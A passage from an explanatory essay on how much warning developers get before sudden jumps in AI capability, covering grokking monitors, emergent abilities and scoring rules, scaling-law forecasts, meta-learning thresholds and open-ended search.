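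This happened because the combined monitor had learned, to avoid false alarms, which circumstances normally accompany a jump, and the new recipe changed those circumstances. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe got 12,400 steps of warning by combining that probe with limits on weight size taken from earlier research into the mechanism rather than fitted to this data. Alarm thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on digits, and vice versa.

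A new paradigm is a much larger change of recipe than any of these. A monitor tuned on language models could therefore give no warning throughout the development of a brain-like system, so the lack of a warning would not be reassuring. To forecast a jump from its mechanism, the laboratory would have to know which parts make up general competence and which of them forms first. Its researchers might have a theory about this, but it would be untested until the system worked.

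They would also lack successful runs to learn from. Howe set the forecast range using 15 runs in which the ability had already appeared. The first system to reach general competence has no such earlier runs, although a laboratory could practise forecasting the same system's lesser abilities and hope the pattern carries over.

Cost is less of an obstacle for the laboratory Byrnes imagines than for today's leading developers, who can't afford dozens of full-sized runs, let alone runs designed to fail. Each of Byrnes's runs would cost about $13,000, so 45 of them, the number in Howe's first experiment, would cost about $600,000.

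### How far the toy results carry

Grokking is probably a poor model of how large systems develop, because it requires a network to train repeatedly on the same small set of examples, whereas language models mostly see new text. When Nanda and colleagues gave small networks a constant supply of new examples, performance on training and unseen examples improved together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. They also eliminated it in arithmetic, which suggests that the delay depends more on the training conditions than on the task.

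The broader finding, that a circuit can develop steadily while performance is flat, has better support. Abrupt changes still occurred in Nanda's networks when they never saw the same example twice, and induction heads appear in models with billions of weights. But larger models are harder to monitor. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models with about a billion active weights each. Only about a third of the heads in the induction circuit were the same at the end of training as when it first formed, so a monitor that watched only the original heads would have lost track of most of the circuit.

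Induction heads are also an unusually easy case, because researchers have known the circuit for years and can test it with random tokens. No one has a comparable account of how a model learns to plan a research project or run a business, and Howe says that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. The forecasting experiments used small models, and each successful one concerned a single ability.

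The biggest difference between these experiments and Byrnes's prediction is that each experiment follows one design through one training run, whereas he expects the jump to come mainly from better designs. Olsson's one-layer transformers are a small example of a jump from a design change. Training them for longer would never have produced induction heads, but adding one adjustable number per head made induction possible. In Howe's one-layer runs, the induction score stayed near zero throughout, and none of the measurements gave any sign that such a small design change would be enough.

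## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within one training run. Developers of language models more often compare finished models of different sizes, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly in these comparisons too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

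They collected dozens of examples from published tests. In most, the model saw a few solved problems and then had to solve a new one. The table gives the smallest tested model that showed each ability. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model, and LaMDA and PaLM are Google's.

| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
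| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (a test called MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

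The last row shows the risk of giving up on a method too early. When GPT-3 failed that test at every size, its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Google later scored well above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

These thresholds can change with how a model is trained. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with similar compute to the company's earlier Gopher, did well on MMLU with a quarter as many weights.

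### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

success = *p*^20

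| Accuracy per step | Tasks completed | Average wrong steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

A researcher who marks only completed tasks sees almost nothing until *p* is about 0.85 and then a steep climb. One who counts wrong steps sees gradual improvement from the same answers. Anyone who knows the number of steps can also undo the distortion by taking the twentieth root of the success rate, much as Fermi's group straightened its curve by plotting an inverse. (In real tasks the steps aren't independent, so the formula is only approximate.)

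Small tests exaggerate the effect. At *p* = 0.70 a model completes about one task in 1,250, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more than nine times out of ten.

Gaps between model sizes can also make a curve look sharper. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer took three correct steps, the accuracy per step would be 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per step would then have risen more slowly between the last two models, by about 13 points per doubling of size, than between the first two, where it rose by about 19.

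Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four versions of GPT-3 multiply 2-digit numbers and add 4-digit ones. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they instead counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest version scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted.

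They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Wei and colleagues had drawn on heavily. It uses 39 main scoring rules, of which at most five produced a jump. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two rules: exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice score that depends only on the model's top option. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

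The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild small photographs got steadily more accurate as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures rebuilt to within a fixed error, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced every reported jump. The researchers explicitly allow that some may be genuine.

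### Why some jumps are still real

For many uses, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. A program that gets 19 of 20 accounting steps right still produces the wrong accounts. In such cases usefulness does jump, and the finer score is valuable because it helps researchers anticipate it.

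That warning depends on someone choosing the right finer score beforehand. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, because Schaeffer's paper does not explain which measures will jump or when. A finer score for addition can be based on its obvious steps, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for founding a company.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 tests, scores rose from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam collections among these four, they also tracked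 the probability the model assigned to the right answer and found the same threshold.

The four tests are not fully independent, since two are exam collections and the other two are the same maths problems in English and Chinese. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens used in that experiment. But models of different sizes scored similarly when they had the same loss, so the apparent threshold in size may be a threshold in loss, which a smaller model can reach with more training. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA, a later model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with only 13 billion weights.

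### Models that differ only by chance

Jumps can also come from random variation between training runs, which researchers usually miss because they train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, yet at many sizes one group mostly succeeded and another mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. With one run per size, the same experiment could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

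The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. There was also a minimum depth, as single-layer networks never learned the longer additions, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, randomised part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the material, some copies scored close to zero on MMLU while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about 25% or higher. The two groups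 of smaller copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which is a much more basic ability than knowing the subjects.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a similar role for chance in language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required.

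An occasional success in a small model could therefore be an early warning, but only if the developer repeats the training run. If one run in ten produces the ability, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can afford that many runs for small models but not for the largest.

### How far ahead can researchers forecast?

Once models score above chance on a test, their results can be used to predict the scores of models trained with far more compute. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's test results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Forecasting is much harder while every available model still scores at chance.

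The 2023 paper on scoring rules recommended continuous scores for this purpose. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the same three authors and others, found that these are not always enough. On a multiple-choice science test, the probability that models gave to the right answer, out of everything they might have written, closely followed training compute for about 90% of questions (a correlation above 0.75). That fell to about 40% of questions when the right answer was compared only with the wrong options. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% and still get the question wrong, because a wrong option has risen from 5% to 25%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and switching to the Brier score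 did not solve the problem.

Another approach pools many families of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard test results for 77 public models and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. Calling these numbers *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, they predicted the share *s* of a harder task that a model would get right from

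ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃

Within a model family, each *S* rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families gain more from compute than others. The researchers fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They also published their forecasts before testing 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. Four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the forecasts were far more accurate than those based on compute alone.

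These forecasts give less advance warning than they seem to. Some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, and the formula requires the new model's own results on the standard tests, so someone has to build the model first or forecast those results separately.

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast the threshold using only models below it. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that this made the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models. More examples moved the threshold further. They described the score by

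score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

where *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is the rate of improvement afterwards and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the threshold was

*E* = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *C*

They fitted *k*, *α* and *C* to the small models, then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast of when larger models will succeed without fine-tuning.

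On all four tests the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. The researchers then removed their best small models to see how early the method would have worked. It worked across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU, 3.9-fold on school maths problems (GSM8K), 2.3-fold on judging grammar and 1.9-fold on common-sense questions. Forecasts made any earlier mostly missed by more than 0.1. The two GPT-3 models in the table of emergent abilities are more than 13-fold apart in compute, so even the best of these forecasts would not have covered the gap between them.

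An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large difference in model size. For Meta's LLaMA 2, the same researchers forecast that competence on a hard programming test would begin at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never built such a model on the same data, so nobody can check the forecast.

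A method from November 2026 reaches much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by degrees until weak models can score on it. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. If *C* is the logarithm of compute and *H* is the amount of help, the score follows an S-shaped curve in

*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

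More help therefore acts like more compute. The researchers fit the curve to small models at many levels of help, then use it to predict a large model's score at *H* = 0.

Using hints and models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, researchers forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and an ordinary forecast from the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

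Chance also affected the forecasts on that GSM8K series. Their average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several models at most sizes, but 10.2 points when they trained only one model per size. All the target models already existed, so the method has not yet been shown to work for a model that nobody has trained.

### Where prediction stands

Results from other recent studies depend on which tasks they include and how they measure success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, scores fell as models improved, moved erratically or jumped. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and then fell in another's, although both groups used some of the same training text. By contrast, *Revisiting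 the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that a simple formula relating accuracy directly to compute works well.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue the curves instead of choosing a formula for them. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. But it extends scores that researchers have already observed, and a low average error can hide a large error on the one task where scores jump.

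Changes in training methods can also make a good forecast out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used older models to estimate the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimates held for later models on four of six tasks, with an error below 2% in the share of models they covered. In mathematics, the highest scores for the same pretraining compute rose each year. Better training after pretraining is a likely reason, and a forecast based on size alone would have missed it.

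Forecasting is now useful when the test is known, the training method is stable and the family of models is well measured. A developer can't yet assume that it will work for an untested ability, and forecasting the wrong ability gives no warning of the one that matters.

### What a new paradigm would lack

Language models supply plenty of data for these forecasts, because even weak ones can attempt thousands of tests and make some progress on many. The laboratory Byrnes imagines could also cheaply produce a series of models, with many seeds at each size, but it would struggle to find a test on which any of them scored above zero.

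Hints would help only if the system could use them. In the GSM8K series, models trained with less than 10²² operations got at most 12% of answers right even when given the whole worked solution. A brain-like system that had not yet learned to read could not use a written solution at all. Letting a stronger model guide the system's answers would require a stronger model that uses the same tokens. Ruan's formula relies on a pattern of abilities common to existing language models, and a system that learned differently might not show that pattern.

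Testing models of several sizes can also miss the effect of a new design, as a single training run can. In Zhao's addition experiment, a researcher who tested only single-layer networks would have seen them fail at every width and had no reason to expect success at three layers.

The laboratory could instead look for a task with adjustable difficulty. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research on board games in which the curve relating compute to performance shifted as the board grew but kept its shape. Researchers could therefore use small boards to estimate how much compute a large one would need. To use this approach for general intelligence, they would need easy problems that require the same abilities as the hard ones, and they can't confirm that the abilities are the same until some system solves both.

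## Do systems that learn how to learn give less warning?

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. It uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system learns a single task, such as sorting pictures into ten kinds after seeing some labelled examples. In the outer loop, a training algorithm repeats this over many tasks and adjusts the system's weights so that the inner loop works better. The inner loop is often a form of in-context learning, in which case only the outer loop changes the weights.

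Suppose the network sees *n* examples of each task in turn and has to predict every label before seeing it. The outer loop then minimises

average over tasks of (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ)

where loss₂, for instance, is the loss on the second example after the network has seen the first. A network can do well by this formula without becoming a general learner. It could memorise the answers to every training task, or learn to recognise which of those tasks it is facing.

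| What the network has learned | On familiar tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The answers to each task | Good from the first example | Poor throughout |
| To recognise familiar tasks | Improves with more examples | Poor throughout |
| To learn | Improves with more examples | Improves with more examples |

By the last example, all three networks may score well on familiar tasks. Only new tasks show which of them can learn.

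### From memorising tasks to learning them

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) investigated the conditions under which a general learner forms. The researchers made a huge number of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every picture with the same random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. A network could work out the new labels only from that task's examples.

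Researchers trained transformers of many sizes on different numbers of tasks. Those trained on few tasks memorised them. With more tasks, the transformers learned to recognise familiar ones, and with at least 8,192 tasks, large enough transformers could learn tasks they had never seen. A simpler network that saw one picture at a time never made this shift from memorising to learning new tasks, and the number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size.

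The researchers then gave a transformer trained on altered digits 99 labelled examples of other kinds of images and asked it to classify the hundredth. The table compares the transformer's accuracy with that of a network trained in the ordinary way on the same examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Pictures | Transformer | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
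| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer had therefore acquired a learning method that worked on pictures unlike any it was trained on. It still had little practical value, since anyone with thousands of examples would do better with ordinary training. Versions just short of the transition were useless on new tasks. Combining the transformer with a conventional image network made it more useful, raising its accuracy on the photographs to about 45%.

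Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with 32 random seeds at each number of tasks. Near the transition, at around 6,000 tasks, whether a run memorised or learned to learn depended on chance, and almost no runs fell in between. The change was much smoother for clothing than for digits, so the same method can give gradual warning on one kind of material and very little on another.

Progress within a single run could also be abrupt. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the loss stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the flat period, the network was memorising small accidental patterns in the training data, which made its loss on new tasks worse. Even a developer who was testing the network on new tasks would have seen its performance decline just before the sudden improvement.

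This plateau disappeared when the researchers used the same labelling for part of every batch of training examples, and memorising then led smoothly into learning. They suspect that natural data, including language, contains many such easy parts. If so, a system that learns from human text should show more gradual progress than one trained on artificial tasks of uniform difficulty.

Kirsch and colleagues also tried to produce grokking in networks that had memorised 1,024 or 16,384 tasks. Longer training and stronger weight decay did not turn these networks into learners, but adding tasks did. A jump is therefore more likely after a developer gives a memorising network more tasks than after they train it for longer on the same ones.

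### How many tasks are enough?

Pictures have no known best score, so it is hard to say how close a network is to learning as well as possible. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem that does have one. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. An example consists of eight random numbers, **x**, and a result:

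*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise

After seeing up to 15 examples, the transformer has to predict *y* for another **x**. The researchers varied *M*, the number of different hidden lists used in training, and compared the transformer with two ideal methods.

The ideal memoriser knows all *M* lists and averages them, giving each list a weight proportional to

exp(−*S*/2*σ*²)

where *S* is the sum of that list's squared errors on the examples so far and *σ*² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A list whose total is higher by 1 gets about a seventh of the weight. The ideal general learner uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples directly and works for any hidden list.

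With up to about 64 lists, the transformer matched the memoriser. It was nearly perfect on familiar lists and poor on new ones. As *M* increased further, its predictions for new lists improved smoothly until they were about as good as ridge regression's. Its error on familiar lists rose over the same range, so anyone testing only familiar lists would have seen performance get worse.

When the researchers kept *M* fixed and gave the transformer more training examples, the effect depended sharply on whether *M* was above or below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Below it, the extra training made the transformer behave more like the memoriser. Above it, the transformer became more general, even though memorising would have reduced its training loss further.

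For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and doubling both the length of the hidden lists and the number of examples roughly doubled it.

Below the threshold, small transformers also became more general early in training, then less so. The step at which they were most general grew roughly as *M*^0.47, so it came about twice as late with four times as many lists. A tester who examines only the finished model could miss an earlier saved copy that is a better general learner.

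### A race between memorising and learning

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found that a small transformer started to generalise for a reason other than running out of room to memorise. They created *K* random items, each with one of two labels. The transformer saw *N* labelled items, usually 100, followed by one of them again without its label. It could predict the missing label by memorising the labels of all *K* items, or by looking back for the matching item and copying its label, much as an induction head copies a word. Only looking back works for new items.

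The transformer memorised when *K* was well below about 10,000 and learned to look back when it was well above. The memorising part had enough capacity for every number of items that Nguyen and Reddy tested, up to 50,000, so the outcome depended on which method the network learned first. The pressure to learn to look back is proportional to the errors that memorising still leaves. If the network finishes memorising first, that pressure disappears and it never learns the general method of looking back.

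Nguyen and Reddy worked out how long each method takes to learn:

time to learn to look back ∝ *N* × e^(−*β*)

time to memorise ∝ *K*^0.7

Here *β* is the strength of the looking-back connection at the start of training, which is random and small. The threshold, *K**, is the number of items at which the two times are equal:

*K** ∝ (*N* × e^(−*β*))^(1/0.7)

The theory therefore predicts that the threshold grows as *N*^1.43. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41. If the threshold is 10,000 items when the transformer sees 100 at a time, it should be about 27,000 when it sees 200.

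This makes the threshold partly predictable. The researchers got the figure of 0.7 from separate networks that only memorised, so they could predict the exponent without observing the transition. But the formula also has an unknown constant, which can be found only by observing one transition. The law can therefore help to forecast a second transition but not the first, whereas Fermi's group could forecast the first chain reaction.

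Chance limits the forecast too. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, most networks either learned to look back fairly early or never did. Lowering *β* by just 0.1 raises the threshold by about 15%. The threshold also rose greatly when every sequence contained exactly 50 items with each label, a detail few developers would think to record. This happened because a slight imbalance normally nudges the network towards the general method.

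The exponent also does not apply to other problems. Doubling the number of examples multiplies Nguyen and Reddy's threshold by about 2.7, but the regression threshold only doubled, even though the hidden lists also became longer. Nguyen and Reddy say more work is needed to find out how far their results apply to larger models, which may contain many competing circuits, and to natural tasks, where memorising and generalising are harder to separate.

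### Do larger systems show the same jump?

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a much larger meta-learner that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can experiment in early attempts and use what it found in later ones.

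Extra attempts improved the agent's score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of delays in the controls. The humans could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another.

Performance rose smoothly as the researchers enlarged the transformer inside the agent from 6 million to 265 million weights. It also rose when they increased the number of available training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, especially for larger models. But even 200 million tasks is thousands of times more than the thresholds in the toy experiments. The agent may have crossed a threshold well below the range DeepMind tested, so these results are only weak evidence that no threshold exists.

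Changing the design made a more abrupt difference. A recurrent network without attention could not adapt in this world, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Kirsch and colleagues found similarly that, with pictures, the amount of working memory was a much better predictor of the ability to learn than the number of weights. An observer who judged these systems by the number of weights would have missed the most important feature.

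Partial versions of the agent could solve some tasks, so its developers had many signs of progress, but none of those tasks had commercial value. In this respect the agent resembles self-play, which also improved visibly without producing anything that people bought.

Meta-learning can also discover the rule that other systems use to learn. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) trained a network that determines how game-playing agents adjust their weights. The rule was random at first. The outer loop ran many agents, measured how well they learned, and changed the rule to make them learn better. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar games, and the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult tests.

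The rule became stronger as the researchers added more games, and more varied and complex ones. Researchers also had about five years' notice, because in 2020 *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) reported a rule learned entirely in toy worlds that achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari. A learned rule has little practical use as long as rules written by people work better, so its value can jump when it overtakes them, as in the translation example. After that, it could speed up research on every system trained with it.

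### Models that keep learning after release

Most AI systems stop changing once developers release them, as *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) observes. Several groups are now trying to change this. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets existing language models update some of their weights while in use, without retraining them from scratch. *Meta-TTL* (2026) applies the two loops to written instructions. An agent revises its own instructions between attempts at a task, and an outer loop looks for better guidance for revising them.

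These methods build on products that people already pay for, so even a modest improvement could be worth selling. In that respect they are much more like an incremental paradigm than the picture experiments were. They are also still unreliable. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of inserting new facts into language models and found that no method was consistently the best. One well-known method, ROME, kept the new facts at all 13 settings tested but disturbed unrelated behaviour at every one.

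*In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that safety tests and outside approvals refer to one particular set of weights. When a model learns after release, those weights change, and the results describe a model that is no longer in use. A model could pass every test on the day of its release and acquire a worrying ability a month later. To anticipate that, testers would need to measure how quickly it learns unfamiliar tasks as well as what it can already do.

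### What developers and outsiders could measure

People who watch sales or scores on familiar tasks get less warning from meta-learning than from ordinary training. Developers can get much more warning by testing models on new tasks, if they train several models at each of many levels of task diversity and compare each model's first answer on a task with its last. In the regression experiment, performance on new tasks improved as diversity increased roughly 500-fold, from 64 lists to the threshold.

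This warning may not allow much time. Scrambled pictures take almost no effort to produce, so a developer could go from 64 tasks to 32,768 between one training run and the next. The warning appears only if someone trains models on numbers of tasks in between.

A developer can also keep the tasks fixed and train for longer. In the regression experiment, this made the network more general on one side of the threshold and less general on the other, so the change showed which side the network was on. Nobody has shown that this test works for a large system, but it needs only one extra run and, unlike Nguyen and Reddy's law, doesn't require a previous transition.

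Only the developer, or someone with the same access, can vary the training tasks. Outside testers could try a finished model on new tasks, but they couldn't be sure the tasks were new without knowing what it trained on. Oh and colleagues released their code and the weights of one discovered rule, so anyone can examine it. A secretive laboratory might release nothing. Its hardware might not attract attention either, since most of Kirsch's experiments could run on a single graphics chip, although mapping the transition took up to 1,000 runs.

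Even with full access, testers need a way to count tasks, which is easy for scrambled digits and lists of numbers. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. A brain-like system that learned from one long stream of experience would pose the same problem, and its developers might not know whether they had given it the equivalent of 64 tasks or 30,000.

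## Does open-ended search give less warning?

Open-ended search keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed final goal, and biological evolution is the usual example. Such a search often generates its own training tasks, whereas researchers supplied the tasks in the meta-learning experiments.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. Suppose an observer has seen the first *t* products and tries to predict product number *T*, with an average error of *L*(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

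novelty: for any *t* and any *T* after it, some still later product *T*′ has *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*)

learnability: *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

Novelty means that there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more products makes later ones easier to predict. Random static on a television doesn't stay novel, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help a viewer predict the next one.

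This definition implies that outsiders get less warning if a laboratory stops publishing, as the fission physicists did in 1940. They have only the old results to go on, and later results become increasingly hard to predict from them. People who can keep watching the work do better, but only while they understand what they see. Hughes and colleagues warn that human oversight gets harder as the system's products grow more complex, and describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

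They also argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because doing things no human can would require it to form and test its own ideas, not just learn from what people have written. They expected language models trained on fixed collections of text to stop improving soon. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show no such plateau, though this may be due to better methods as well as larger models. AlphaGo met their definition of open-endedness, but only in Go. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent met it for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off.

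In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can keep producing new and learnable things without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the minimum information an agent needs about its environment to earn a given reward. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can make this amount grow in proportion to time. An agent with 1,000 possible actions never needs more than about 10 bits, which is enough to identify any one of them, so its environment can't be open-ended however long it explores. Their measure is hard to apply outside simple mathematical problems, but the objection is sound, and a stream of surprising results could easily be a false alarm.

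*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes using open-ended search to create general intelligence. An AI-generating algorithm would learn a network's design, its learning rule, and its training environments. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers work out the parts of an intelligent system themselves, and thinks either could succeed first. A laboratory following Clune's plan would be working on a threshold paradigm if nothing it produced along the way had commercial value.

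### Steps that do not resemble the goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look like steps away from it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the networks at random and favoured those with higher scores. In one version, robots scored more for finishing closer to the goal. In another, they scored more for finishing far from where other robots had finished:

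novelty score = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Here the *d*s are the squared distances to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots. The score does not depend on where the goal is. In a third version, the algorithm picked robots at random.

| Maze | Search for novelty | Search for the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
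| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not given |

In the hard maze, closeness to the goal was useless as a warning signal because the robots that finished nearest were often in dead ends, while those on the right path were further away. A map of everywhere the robots had been would have been more useful, since an enclosed maze has a limited area to explore. But removing two walls made the map uninformative too, because robots could keep finishing in new places outside the maze without learning to get through it.

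*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument by claiming that the more ambitious a goal is, the less we learn about how to reach it by measuring how close we are. General intelligence would then be among the worst cases. A few mazes are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and language models are evidence against it, since training them to reduce a single number, the loss, has made them far more capable.

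### Digital organisms

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes how a complex ability evolved one mutation at a time. The digital organisms were computer programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

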